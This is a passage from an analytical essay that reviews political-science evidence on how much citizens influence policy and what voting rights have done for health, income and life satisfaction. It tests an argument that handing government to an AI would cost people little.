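None of these numbers are about the very rich. A couple who both teach in public schools in Bakersfield, California, can earn enough to be "affluent" in Gilens's sense. Gilens and Page suspect that multimillionaires hold the real power, but they argue that the opinions of the affluent are a usable stand-in for theirs. In a 2011 survey, the opinions of the top 2% of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10%, but at only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. However, the survey had only 13 suitable questions and 76 respondents in the top 2%.

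In a survey of wealthy people around Chicago, whose average wealth was $14 million, Enns found a correlation of 0.67 between their opinions and the public's. From this he calculated that the opinions of the affluent in Gilens's data must be closer to those of middle-income people than to those of the very rich. So the very rich may well have far more influence than anyone else, as Enns and Gelman both expect, but Gilens's data can't confirm it.

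Enns suggests looking at the public as a whole instead of trying to separate income groups. The public's opinions are almost unrelated to the positions of interest groups, so the two are easy to separate. In a model that includes both, the coefficient is 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups such as unions. These coefficients are on a different scale from the earlier ones, so they can be compared only with one another. The difference between the public and business groups could be due to chance, but the public's coefficient is far from zero.

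This is good evidence that policy tracks public opinion, but weaker evidence that public opinion is the cause. Support among the whole public has a correlation of 0.95 with support among the affluent, so policy would track public opinion about as closely if the government listened only to the affluent. The same could happen if officials listened to nobody but had fairly ordinary opinions themselves. Gelman observed that richer voters differ more in their politics between Republican and Democratic American states than poorer voters do, so officials' positions can match those of richer voters without officials paying them special attention.

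### Democracy by coincidence

In 2015, Gilens and Enns had already debated the difference between policy matching public opinion and public opinion influencing policy. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns asked why middle-income voters don't vote politicians out if politicians ignore them. His answer was that policy ends up about where it would if politicians followed middle-income voters and ignored the affluent.

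Support among the middle and the affluent differed by 10 points or less on 82% of the proposals. On the rest, the two groups' support still had a correlation of 0.68. In one hypothetical case, 72% of the middle and 60% of the affluent want more money for schools, while 52% of the middle and 40% of the affluent want a higher minimum wage. The groups are 12 points apart on both issues, but both favor school funding more, so a politician who can do only one of these things would please either group more by choosing schools.

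In reply, Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, distinguished a group's influence over policy from the match between policy and its preferences. He wrote that, on Enns's account, middle-class Americans either don't notice or don't care that they lack influence, because they are more or less satisfied with what others decide. He also argued that policy did not match their preferences closely enough to satisfy them, since the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured.

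In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns answered that this comparison used only 5.1% of the data, and that about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004 would have been different if the middle had done as well as the affluent. He also cited Omar Bashir (2015), who found that when most of the middle disagreed with most of the affluent, the middle got its way 47% of the time and the affluent 53%.

That last comparison shows less than it seems to. If a government ignored everybody and hardly ever changed anything, whichever group opposed a change would nearly always win. If the middle and the affluent favored change equally often, each would win half the time, though neither had any influence. Enns acknowledged that twenty outcomes can also matter a great deal if the minimum wage is among them. He agreed with Gilens that polls can't capture proposals the affluent keep off the agenda if pollsters never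 ask about them.

Enns (2015) is probably the best empirical support for the little-influence argument. It describes people who are reasonably content with a government they may not steer, because it does roughly what they would have chosen. People might be similarly content under a well-behaved AI government. But Gilens and Page write, "When push comes to shove, actual influence matters," and they have a point about both governments. Middle-income people are protected only as long as those in charge happen to want the same things.

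The coincidence looks weaker when Enns compares strong Democrats with strong Republicans. The correlation between the two groups' support for policies was only 0.43, and policy between 2000 and 2004 was much closer to what strong Republicans wanted.

### Studies from Europe

The United States has unusually many ways to block a law and unusually expensive campaigns, so the American results might not carry over to other countries. But several European studies have also reported that policy responds more to the well-off. Some of them use the criticised method of analysing only the proposals on which groups disagree. Enns gives Wouter Schakel's work on the Netherlands (2021) and Mathisen's on Norway (2022) as examples.

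Other studies keep all the proposals but use the size of the disagreement to predict what the government does. Enns counts among these a 2023 study by Mathisen and colleagues and work on Spain by Noam Lupu and Alejandro Tirado Castro. *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe* (Mathisen, Schakel and colleagues, 2023) also starts from Gilens's work and examines how the inequality depends on which parties are in power.

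The trouble with this second approach is a matter of simple algebra. If *R* is support among the rich and *P* is support among the poor, the model is

chance of adoption = *a* + *b*(*R* − *P*) = *a* + *bR* − *bP*

The model's estimate for the poor is always its estimate for the affluent with the sign reversed, so the two can never both be positive. When Enns applied the model to Gilens's data, he got 2.70 for the affluent and −2.70 for the poor.

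In the example with four invented policies, the 10-point shift makes *b* 0.25, so the model gives the poor a weight of −0.25. If we read the shift as extra weight for the rich, the true weights are 0.75 for the rich and 0.25 for the poor. The model correctly gives the rich more weight but wrongly makes the weight of the poor negative. So these European studies may still be evidence of unequal influence, though they can't show that a government ignores the poor.

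In *The Political Representation of Economic Interests* (2020), Mads Elkjær and Torben Iversen say they think biased methods have misled researchers into believing that governments no longer respond to majorities. They propose a "representative democracy model" in which the middle class has the leading role. In their view, class interests affect policy roughly as one would expect in a representative democracy.

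By contrast, the editors' introduction to *Unequal Democracies*, the book that contains the chapter on northwest Europe, starts from what governments have done. Economic inequality has risen in every rich democracy in North America and Western Europe, while redistribution by the state has stagnated or fallen over three decades. If middle- and low-income voters control policy, it's odd that they haven't demanded more redistribution. They may not want more. According to Enns, American support for redistribution has moved in much the same way among the poor and the rich. But we would still need to know what shapes people's preferences.

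### Where opinions come from

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels make a sweeping case against voters' influence in *Democracy for Realists* (2016). They argue that most people choose a party out of loyalty to a group, such as their religion, class or race, rather than because they agree with its policies, and then adopt the party's positions as their own. Gabriel Lenz similarly found that when the 2000 presidential candidates disagreed about investing Social Security money in the stock market, many voters who learned the candidates' positions moved towards the view of the one they already preferred.

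If this is right, even Enns's 3.11 for the public may exaggerate its influence. Suppose a party's leaders decide in January to cut a tax and spend February explaining to their supporters why it's a good idea. A pollster finds 60% in favour in March, and the legislature passes the cut in June. In a dataset like Gilens's, this counts as a success for public opinion because the opinion came before the law, even though the public had no part in causing the law. Gilens and Page argued, reasonably, that this problem couldn't have inflated their own estimate for ordinary citizens, which was already near zero. That argument doesn't apply to an estimate well above zero, such as Enns's.

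Critics have challenged Achen and Bartels on several points, including their claim that voters punish leaders for things no leader controls. Their most famous example is a series of shark attacks in New Jersey in 1916, which they think cost President Woodrow Wilson votes in beach communities. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall studied fatal shark attacks and presidential elections over more than a century and found little evidence of such an effect. Their finding weakens that example, but it doesn't show that people form opinions independently of parties.

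A better reply comes from research by Christopher Wlezien and Stuart Soroka, who compare the public to a thermostat. When a government spends more on something, such as defence, people tend to want smaller further increases. If they merely copied their leaders, they should want larger ones. So the public as a whole seems to notice roughly what the government does and shift its preferences in the opposite direction, even if many individuals know little about policy.

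Adopting a party's opinion can also be sensible. A woman who doesn't have time to study pension law may trust the party that has usually stood up for people like her. She still has some influence over the party if she would stop supporting it when it cut her pension, though Achen and Bartels would doubt that many voters do this. Their argument probably shows that voters have less control than in the textbook account, where people have policy views and elect whoever shares them, but it doesn't show that politicians could do whatever they liked and keep their voters.

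### What P1 can still claim

P1's claim that citizens have almost no influence is still true of nearly every individual. Gilens's data no longer support the claim for citizens as a group, because the methods that produce an estimate near zero would do so even if ordinary people had a good deal of influence. The data don't refute the claim either. Public opinion and policy move together, but no one has shown how much of that is due to the public. Enns notes that even authoritarian governments take some account of what people think.

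A more defensible version of P1 would be that citizens of democracies have limited and probably unequal influence. In the United States, a proposal is more likely to pass if the well-off like it more than other people do, and even a change that 80% of the public wants has less than an even chance of passing within four years. This is a serious complaint about American democracy, and it leaves room for an AI government to do better.

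But the little-influence argument is only that citizens have almost no influence. If citizens together have some influence, we can't treat its loss to an AI government as negligible in P4. How much the loss would matter depends on what that influence has done for people, which a correlation between polls and laws can't measure.

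## What voting rights have done for health, income and safety

P3, the claim that influence adds little to welfare, is wrong if governments look after people partly because they need their votes. Researchers test this by comparing groups that got the vote with similar groups that didn't, or that got it later.

Suppose, with invented figures, that child deaths fall by 30% in a state that lets women vote in 1911, and by 20% over the same years in a neighbouring state that waits until 1920. In a difference-in-differences study, researchers would attribute the extra 10 percentage points to the vote. This is valid only if deaths would have fallen equally fast in both states without the law, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the law, so researchers usually check whether deaths followed similar trends in the two states before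 it.

### Women's votes and child deaths

Wyoming let women vote in 1869, when it was still a territory. Before the Nineteenth Amendment gave women the vote across the United States in 1920, 29 of the 48 states had passed some form of women's suffrage. Miller (2008), in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, used the differences in timing to see whether child deaths in each state departed from their earlier trend when the law changed.

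Child mortality fell by 8 to 15% after women's suffrage laws passed, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide. The fall came entirely from fewer deaths from infectious diseases such as diphtheria and diarrhoeal disease, which fits Miller's explanation. In 1900, about one in five children born in American cities died before the age of five. Scientists had only recently learned how much boiled milk and clean hands could help, and parents still had to be told. Public health spending also rose after the laws passed, by about 20% in Miller's early draft and by more in the published version, and the money paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns.

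Legislators seem to have reacted before they knew how women would vote. In 1921, Congress passed the Sheppard-Towner Act, which put more than a million dollars a year into the health of mothers and babies. One historian quoted by Miller thought the main force behind it was fear of punishment at the polls. By the end of the decade, politicians had learned that women didn't vote as a bloc, and in 1929 Congress let the programme lapse. Morgan-Collins (2018) notes that women lost some of their early gains.

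Miller found the same effect in states that passed their own suffrage laws and in states that had to accept the Nineteenth Amendment, and a state's characteristics in 1900 didn't predict when it would act. This makes it less likely that the effect arose because states that cared more about children also chose to let women vote. The women's clubs that campaigned for the vote also campaigned for clean milk, so they might have caused both changes. Miller could check this for only one of the big organisations, whose local strength had no clear link with the timing of the laws.

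The effect is large, but he attributes only about a tenth of the fall in child mortality between 1900 and 1930 to suffrage. Clean water, better food and new medical knowledge would have saved many children even if women had not been able to vote. Studies of franchise extensions in Europe also tend to find much smaller effects on public spending than the American studies do, and sometimes none.

Some benefits may have taken much longer to appear. Bhalotra, Clarke and colleagues studied the arrival of the first antibiotics in the United States in 1937, which allowed doctors to treat infections after childbirth. Deaths of mothers fell further in states where women could vote before 1920. The researchers suggest that a longer history of women in politics had made people there readier to accept the drugs, but those states may have been quicker to adopt new things in general.

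### Brazil's voting machines

Every adult in Brazil already had the right to vote in 1994, but using it was hard. In the 1998 election, a voter in São Paulo had to choose one of 1,265 candidates for the state legislature, along with a governor, a president and members of both houses of Congress. On a paper ballot, she had to write each candidate's name or number in the right box. Almost a quarter of Brazilian adults couldn't read or write a simple note, and officials threw out ballots they couldn't assign to anybody.

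In the mid-1990s, Brazil's electoral authority developed an electronic voting machine with a keypad like a telephone's. When a voter typed a number, the machine displayed the candidate's photograph or warned her that the number matched no one. There weren't enough machines in 1998, so only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters got them. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, compared municipalities just above that line with those just below it, which had similar income, schooling and population. The machines raised the share of valid votes by about 12 percentage points, and by more where more people were illiterate. The two groups had similar shares of valid votes in 1994, when everyone used paper, and in 2002, when everyone used machines.

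Turnout didn't change, and many of those whose paper ballots officials discarded presumably went home thinking that they had voted. They may have had much the same sense of agency with either method, but they had influence only when they voted by machine.

State governments pay for a good part of Brazil's public health system, which poorer people rely on and richer people often avoid. Fujiwara used the order in which the machines arrived to test whether the states responded to the new votes. In a state where 80% of voters lived in places above the line, that 80% switched to machines in 1998 and the other 20% in 2002. In a state with 20% above the line, 20% switched in 1998 and 80% in 2002. If the machines led to more health spending, it should have grown faster in the first state after 1998 and in the second state after 2002.

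A complete switch from paper ballots to voting machines raised the share of a state's budget that went to health by 3.4 percentage points over roughly eight years, about a third of the average share. Among mothers who hadn't finished primary school, the share who had at least seven prenatal visits rose by 7 points, although that estimate is imprecise. The share of their babies born underweight fell by about half a point from an average of 7.7%. There were no similar changes among more educated mothers.

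There are only 27 states, so a few unusual ones could matter, though Fujiwara got similar results when he left out one state at a time. Another event that followed the same odd timetable could also explain the pattern, but it's hard to think of one. Total spending didn't clearly rise, so the money came from other parts of the budget, mostly a category called administration and planning. The spending that was cut might have been waste or might have included projects that people valued.

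According to *Free or fair elections*, another study of the machines, they also made it harder to cheat during the count and relatively more attractive to vote twice. Health care may therefore have improved more because the count became more honest than because ballots became easier. This hardly matters for P3, because either way health care for the poor improved when their votes began to count.

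### The Voting Rights Act

Southern American states used literacy tests for decades to stop Black citizens from registering to vote. Officials administered them so unfairly that being able to read often made no difference. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 abolished the tests in the South. Between 1964 and 1968, the average Black registration rate rose from 33.8% to 56.5% in the southern states that had used the tests, and from 60% to 71.4% in those that hadn't.

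Cascio and Washington (2012), in *Valuing the Vote*, tested whether state funding shifted toward places with more new Black voters after 1965. They compared counties with larger and smaller Black populations, in states that had used literacy tests and states that had not. For every extra 10 percentage points of Black population, state transfers per head grew by an additional 5% over a decade and a half in the literacy-test states. For the average county in those states, this came to 12.4%, or almost 5% of the county's revenue, since nearly 40% of local government revenue in the South came from the states. Most of the transfers paid for schools, and Black teenagers in the same places became more likely to be enrolled.

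The southern states had no Black governors in these years and very few Black legislators, so white politicians must have made most of these decisions. George Wallace, the governor of Alabama, promised permanent segregation in his 1963 inaugural speech. In his 1971 speech he said the state belonged to Black and white people alike, and he was soon courting Black voters.

The study's findings depend on how comparable the two groups of states are. School desegregation and the redrawing of electoral districts were changing the South in the same years, and might have changed the literacy-test states more. Cascio and Washington got similar results when they accounted for these changes, and found similar trends in the two groups before 1965, but they acknowledge they can't prove the comparison is sound.

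The evidence on deaths is less encouraging. In 1975, Congress extended the Voting Rights Act to places with low turnout and large language minorities, including all of Texas and Arizona. In *Political Power and Mortality*, Venkataramani, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) compared death rates in 256 newly covered counties with those in 1,862 others, weighted to match the covered counties' earlier trends.

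| Age | Change in death rate, non-white people | Change in death rate, white people |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | −13.2% | −6.4% |
| 5–19 | −5.8% | +4.9% (imprecise) |
| 20–49 | −8.3% | +2.4% (imprecise) |
| 50 and over | Women −4.8%, men +3.1% (weak evidence) | +3.4% |

The improvements for young children were gradual, as we would expect if better services caused them, but deaths among white adults began to rise in the first year. Incomes rose for all groups, so poverty doesn't explain the additional deaths. Venkataramani and colleagues think that many white people felt their status was threatened, that the stress damaged their health, and that some retaliated against Black men. In their data, deaths among older white adults and older non-white men rose most in less educated counties, which is consistent with this explanation.

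Their explanation is plausible but indirect. Stress from a perceived loss of status would have to kill a lot of people quickly, and Texas and Arizona may have differed from the rest of the country in ways that the weighting missed. The estimates also give small counties and big cities equal weight, and the effects look smaller when places are weighted by population. If the estimates are right, the extra deaths among older white people outnumbered the lives saved, because there were so many more older white people.

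People in the South have also lost the vote, which is closer to what the little-influence argument is about. After Southern states disenfranchised Black men from 1890 onwards, funding for Black schools fell sharply. In 2013, the Supreme Court ended federal supervision of voting rules in places the Act had covered. According to Venkataramani and colleagues, those places quickly brought back barriers to voting. Other researchers found that Black workers' economic position soon worsened.

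In all of these cases, though, other people could still vote. When Black southerners lost the vote, white voters could take the money for their own schools. If an AI government abolished elections, no group of voters would remain to do this. To learn what happens when nearly everyone gains or loses the vote together, we have to compare countries, which is much harder.

### Democracy and income

Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, studied 175 countries between 1960 and 2010, a period with 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it. They estimate that becoming a democracy raises a country's GDP per head by about 20% after 25 years, or about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

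Countries tend to become democracies just after an economic slump, so a simple comparison would mix up the effects of democracy with those of the slump and the recovery. Acemoglu and colleagues dealt with this in three ways. They controlled for each country's recent GDP. They compared new democracies with autocracies that had been about as likely to democratise, judging by their recent GDP. Finally, they used the fact that democracy spreads in regional waves, so a country is more likely to democratise when its neighbours have just done so. All three methods gave an effect on GDP of roughly 20 to 25%.

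They also found that democracies invest more, provide more schooling and health care, and have less unrest, though they call this evidence less clear-cut. Acemoglu told MIT News that autocracies often hand out special favours to cronies, and that democracies are more willing to end those favours.

The measure of democracy behind the 20% figure covers several things that usually arrive together, such as free elections, limits on the executive and, to a lesser extent, civil rights, so we can't tell how much of the 20% is due to voting. An AI government that kept independent courts and a free press might preserve some of the effect.

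The estimate has held up in several re-analyses. *Mastering Panel 'Metrics* (2019) re-estimates the same kind of model with corrections for known statistical biases and finds long-run effects of 16 to 26%. *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024) uses a method designed for very small samples to study Benin, which became a democracy in the early 1990s. It estimates that the benefit, averaged over the years to 2018, was about 4 to 5% of the country's 2015 income per head.

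*The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (Pesaran and Smith, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. The standard method assumes that new technology raises output at the same rate everywhere, so that all countries have the same long-run growth rate. But a country with good ports and universities may benefit more from the internet than one without them. If such countries are also more likely to become democracies, the standard estimate of democracy's effect may include growth that came from the ports and universities. When Pesaran and Smith applied the standard method to 148 of the countries, they found nearly the same effect as Acemoglu and colleagues. When they allowed the benefit from technology to vary by country, the estimated effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

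Democracy may still affect income. A method that assumes less is usually less precise, so it can easily miss a real effect. But the estimate also got smaller, and 20% now looks more like an optimistic figure than a central one.

Yusuke Narita and Ayumi Sudo conclude in *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (2021) that democracy has slowed growth since 2000. They use instrumental variables, which are historical facts that influence whether a country is democratic but should have no other link to its recent growth. China had some of its fastest growth in those years, while the United States and Europe had a financial crisis, so the result might not hold for other periods. It is still a reason not to treat democracy's effect on growth as settled.

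There is less research on what happens when democracies break down, partly because they often erode slowly and leave no clear date to study. Coups are easier to date, and Erik Meyersson compared successful coups with failed ones. He found that overthrowing a democracy cut growth in income per head by about one percentage point a year over the next decade. In *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (2023), Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch estimate that GDP per head is about 10% lower 15 years after a populist takes office. Institutions, trade and public finances usually all weaken under these leaders, and the estimate includes the effects of all three.

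### Infant deaths, and Ross's objection

In *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (2012), Masayuki Kudamatsu used surveys from 28 countries to compare the survival of babies born to the same mother before and after her country became democratic. After democratisation, infant mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points, about 12% of the average. Because he compared siblings, a change in which women were having children can't explain the fall. Rising incomes didn't seem to explain it either, so better public health services may have.

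The evidence for adults is similar. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2019 that, excluding deaths from HIV, life expectancy at age 15 was about 3% higher ten years after a country's transition to democracy. In *Democracy and Human Development* (2012), John Gerring, Strom Thacker and Rodrigo Alfaro argue that a country's accumulated experience of democracy predicts its infant mortality better than whether it is currently a democracy. If so, infant mortality might stay low for years after a country gave up elections.

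In *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (2006), Michael Ross disputes the usual reading of this literature, arguing that many studies leave out the autocracies that did best. Statistical models typically drop countries with missing data, such as income figures, and some autocracies with good child health published few statistics. Suppose two democracies lose 30 and 50 children per 1,000, and three autocracies lose 20, 40 and 60. Both groups average 40. If the model drops the autocracy with 20 deaths, the average for autocracies rises to 50, and democracy seems to save lives.

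Ross found that democracy had little or no effect on infant and child mortality once he filled in missing data and accounted for lasting differences between countries. Democracies spent more on health and education, but the benefits seemed to go to middle- and upper-income people.

Ross and Kudamatsu could both be right. Ross averages over many kinds of democracy, while Kudamatsu looks at African countries after the Cold War, where cheap measures such as vaccines could still save many babies. In Brazil, spending shifted towards poor mothers once officials counted their votes. Democracy may do little for poor people if their votes have little effect in practice.

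Some autocracies have very good health records. Cuba reported lower infant mortality than the United States for most of the 2000s and 2010s, although some researchers doubt its figures. Singapore has had the same ruling party since 1959 and has one of the lowest infant mortality rates in the world. In China, life expectancy rose from around 40 to the mid-60s between 1949 and 1980, while democratic India lagged well behind.

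These countries have capable states, which can train nurses and get them to villages. An elected government that can't do this may promise clinics and never build them. Rich countries are more likely to have capable states and to remain democracies, so comparing rich democracies with poor autocracies doesn't tell us much about voting. Studies that follow each country over time, like Acemoglu's, control for differences between countries that never change, but a state can become more capable at about the same time as it becomes democratic. This is one of the better points for the little-influence argument. If state capability matters more than elections, a very capable AI government might keep people healthy without elections.

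### Famines

In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen claimed that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. India's last great famine, in Bengal in 1943, happened under British rule. After independence, India had severe droughts and food shortages but no famine on that scale. China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed about 30 million people, and the government kept its disastrous farm policies for years while people starved.

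Critics cite several counterexamples to Sen's claim that functioning democracies don't have famines. Olivier Rubin (2009) examined food crises in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966, in Malawi in 2002 and in Niger in 2005, all under elected governments. People also starved in southern Sudan in 1988, when the country had an elected prime minister. Defenders of Sen can reply that India's relief effort probably prevented mass deaths in Bihar, that far fewer people died in Malawi and Niger than in the great famines, and that civil war had stopped much of southern Sudan from voting. These replies are reasonable, but if any democracy that has a famine stops counting as "functioning", the claim can never be wrong. A weaker claim, that elected governments rarely let very large numbers of their voters starve, fits the cases well.

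Sen also argued that elections don't prevent deaths that are less visible than those in a famine. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze compared India's ordinary death rate of 12 per 1,000 people a year with China's rate of 7. In India's population of 781 million, the difference came to 3.9 million extra deaths a year. About every eight years, these added up to as many deaths as China's famine had caused.

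China had both one of the fastest improvements in health on record and the deadliest famine of the twentieth century within thirty years, under the same party. Its people couldn't take credit for the improvement or stop the famine.

### Why governments respond to voters

Politicians have much more reason to spend money on people who can vote for them than on people who can't. After 1965, Black southerners were worth courting because they often lived in the same neighbourhoods, tended to vote together, and badly needed schools and paved roads. A governor could improve their roads without announcing it to his segregationist supporters, so he didn't have to choose a side as he would in a vote on a bill.

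Voters can also change who holds office. Brazil's electronic voting machines moved votes towards left-wing parties, and Fujiwara can't separate the rise in health spending caused by new politicians from the rise caused by existing ones changing their minds. Hessel, González Jaramillo and colleagues (2020), in *Increases In Women's Political Representation Associated With Reductions In Child Mortality*, found that deaths among under-fives fell in Brazilian municipalities that elected female mayors, though places that elect women may be improving for other reasons.

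The threat of removal can influence politicians even if nobody carries it out. Congress passed the Sheppard-Towner Act because members feared that women would vote them out. A similar threat may explain why some autocracies do better than others. In *Making Autocracy Work* (2007), Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu argue that dictatorships do well when the people the ruler depends on, such as senior party members, can remove him and keep their own positions. They found that successful autocracies changed leaders more often than unsuccessful ones. Perhaps the most important thing is that somebody can remove a bad ruler, and elections are the most common way to give ordinary people that power.

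Finally, elections and a free press keep rulers informed. During China's famine, local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, and no newspaper or opposition party could contradict them. According to Sen, the government at one point believed it had 100 million more tonnes of grain than it did. Besley and Robin Burgess found in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002) that Indian state governments did more to relieve crop failures where more people read newspapers and elections were more competitive. An AI government could learn of a failed harvest from satellite images, but it might still need a newspaper to find out that people hated its solution.

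### Who gets the benefit

These gains depend on many votes being counted, not on any one person's vote. Imagine a Brazilian woman who never finished primary school, in a state with 3 million voters. Under the paper system, officials throw out 360,000 votes, or 12% of the total, including hers. Counting hers alone would not change the health budget. But if officials count all of them, and the state responds as Fujiwara estimates, the chance that her next baby is underweight falls from about 7.7% to 7.2%, even if she is ill on polling day and doesn't vote.

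The benefits of voting rights went to groups, and often to people who couldn't vote. The children who survived in Miller's study were too young to vote. A foreign nurse who moves to Brazil can't vote for the state legislature, but she can have her baby in the same public clinic as her neighbours. The clinic may be funded because her neighbours can vote, and if they lost that right, she might lose the clinic too.

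The benefits were also uneven. More educated Brazilian mothers, many of whom could pay for private care, did not measurably benefit from the new votes. P3 may be roughly true, at least for health, for people who can buy what they need. It is least convincing for the mothers whose ballots used to be spoiled.

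## Whether people with more say are more satisfied with their lives

Brazilian mothers gained from electronic voting because their state governments spent more on clinics. A say in government could also make people more satisfied directly, whatever the government then does. Suppose Dana's town gets the same bridge, on the same day and at the same price, either after a vote or on the regional engineer's order. If Dana is more satisfied after the vote, the extra satisfaction is procedural utility, which comes from how people reach a decision, apart from what they decide. This is compatible with P3, the claim that influence adds little to welfare beyond perhaps a feeling. But if that feeling is strong and lasting, losing it could make people much worse off, even under an AI government with excellent policies.

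The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer have done much of the work on this idea. Their paper *Beyond Outcomes* (2004) distinguishes several sources of procedural utility. People may like an institution itself, for example democracy because it gives everyone an equal part. They may enjoy an activity, as gamblers do, or care whether others treat them fairly. Procedural utility is hard to measure because people with more say usually also get different policies. If they report being more satisfied in a survey, the reason could be the say itself or the policies.

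### Referendums in the Swiss cantons

Switzerland has 26 cantons, which control much of their own schooling, welfare and policing. Citizens elect a cantonal parliament and can also vote on laws directly. They can use an initiative to propose a law or a change to the canton's constitution, and a referendum to block a law or a large item of spending. The cantons differ in how hard they make it to use either one.

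In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, Frey and Stutzer (2000) scored each canton from 1 (weak rights) to 6 (strong rights). The score averages their ratings of how many signatures campaigners need, how long they have to collect them, and how large new spending must be before citizens can force a vote on it. Geneva scored lowest, at 1.75, and Basel-Landschaft highest, at 5.69.

Frey and Stutzer compared these scores with a 1992 survey that asked 6,134 residents how satisfied they were with their life as a whole on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 8.2, and 29% chose 10. After adjusting for things like age, income, education, employment and the type of community, they found that each extra point on the index raised the share of people who chose 10 by 2.8 percentage points. That makes a difference of 11 percentage points between Geneva and Basel-Landschaft.

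This is a large effect for a political institution. Being in the highest income group instead of the lowest raised the share choosing 10 by only 6.8 percentage points. But income makes surprisingly little difference in surveys like this one, and unemployment makes a lot. Unemployment lowered the share choosing 10 by 21.1 percentage points. It also lowered the average score by about 1.6 points, while the full difference in political say between Geneva and Basel-Landschaft corresponded to just under half a point.

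Frey and Stutzer doubt that satisfied people are simply more inclined to give themselves referendums. They note that citizens began winning these rights in the nineteenth century, often in fights against parliaments they considered arbitrary, and that the cantons' ranking changed only moderately between 1970 and 1996. This is good evidence against that explanation, but something older, such as a regional culture, could still explain both the rights and the satisfaction.

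### Neighbours who can't vote

Direct democracy might raise satisfaction by improving policy, since politicians who fear a referendum may stay closer to what voters want. To separate this effect from procedural utility, Frey and Stutzer compared Swiss citizens with foreign residents, who use the same roads and schools but can't vote on them. If strong rights help only by improving policy, both groups should benefit, but citizens should benefit more if they also like having the rights.

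In the 2004 paper, Frey and Stutzer divided the cantons into those with weak rights and those with strong rights, at a score of 4. Swiss citizens were on average 0.55 points more satisfied than foreigners where rights were weak, and 0.80 points more satisfied where they were strong. The difference of 0.25 points is a rough estimate of procedural utility. Comparing the two gaps removes the effects of anything that makes foreigners less satisfied everywhere, such as living far from their families, and anything that benefits both groups in some cantons, such as better policy.

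The 2000 paper made a similar comparison with the usual adjustments. An extra index point raised the share of completely satisfied people by 3.4 percentage points among citizens and by 1.0 point among foreigners. Frey and Stutzer concluded that about two thirds of the gain came from the procedure and one third from its results.

The two-thirds figure is uncertain. The sample included only 743 foreigners, and when Frey and Stutzer tested the difference between the groups directly in 2000, it was not statistically significant even at the loosest threshold they used. Their 2004 estimate, which used more control variables, was more precise.

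The comparison also assumes that cantons with strong rights treat foreigners no worse than other cantons do. Frey and Stutzer defend this assumption by noting that the national government sets most restrictions on foreigners. But many Swiss municipalities used to let their citizens vote on who could become Swiss. In *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019), a study of about 1,400 municipalities, Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner found that naturalisation rates rose by about 60% once court rulings made elected councils decide instead. So at least one policy that matters greatly to foreigners was harsher when citizens voted on it directly. If cantons with strong rights were also harsher in other ways, the satisfaction gap between citizens and foreigners would widen even if nobody enjoyed having the right to vote.

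### The language border

The biggest problem is that the strength of direct democracy in a Swiss canton is closely related to the language spoken there. In seven cantons most people speak French or Italian, and all seven score below 4 on the index. Of the other 19, where most people speak German, 17 score above 4. Comparing cantons with strong and weak rights is therefore almost the same as comparing German speakers with everybody else, and German speakers tend to report higher life satisfaction. They may have more satisfying lives for reasons unrelated to referendums, or they may just be more willing to choose a high number.

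A difference in how language groups answer could also produce the result for foreigners. Suppose, as an invented example, that German-speaking Swiss habitually give answers a quarter of a point higher than French-speaking Swiss, while immigrants answer as people do in their home countries, wherever in Switzerland they settle. The gap between citizens and foreigners would then be a quarter of a point wider in the German-speaking cantons, which is what Frey and Stutzer found in their raw data. They did adjust for the canton's language, but that adjustment moves everyone in a canton by the same amount, so it can't remove the effect of a habit that only the citizens have.

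Frey and Stutzer instead inferred that French speakers were less satisfied largely because they had weaker rights. In the 2000 paper, people in French-speaking cantons were less satisfied, but most of that difference disappeared once the model included the index, and the effect of the index barely changed. Ticino, the Italian-speaking canton, doesn't fit this pattern, since it has some of the weakest rights in the country but its residents were unusually satisfied.

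Studies with newer data mostly went against the earlier findings. Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008), in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, used the Swiss Household Panel, a survey of the same people every year. Once they controlled for language, they found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction, and none within the language groups either.

Fischer, a member of that team, had also looked at what was different about the 1992 data. In *The Impact of Direct Democracy on Society*, Fischer (2005) points out that the survey deliberately interviewed more old and poor people than their share of the population, because its purpose was to study poverty. Frey and Stutzer corrected for this by giving those interviews less weight. Dropping the surplus interviews should also work, but Fischer warns that the two methods can give quite different results. If the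 effect depends on which method is used, it isn't very reliable.

Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2011), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, used a 2006 survey that asked 5,565 people how satisfied they were with their lives and with how Swiss democracy works. The index of the strength of people's rights had a correlation of 0.82 with how German-speaking a canton was. Neither the strength of these rights nor the number of ballots had a substantial positive effect on life satisfaction in any of 12 models with different combinations of controls for language, religion and cantonal finances.

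They did find some evidence that the number of ballots a canton actually held affected satisfaction with democracy. Going from one ballot a year to twelve was associated with a rise of 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, though in some models the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Individuals' satisfaction with democracy was barely related to their satisfaction with life, with a correlation of 0.09.

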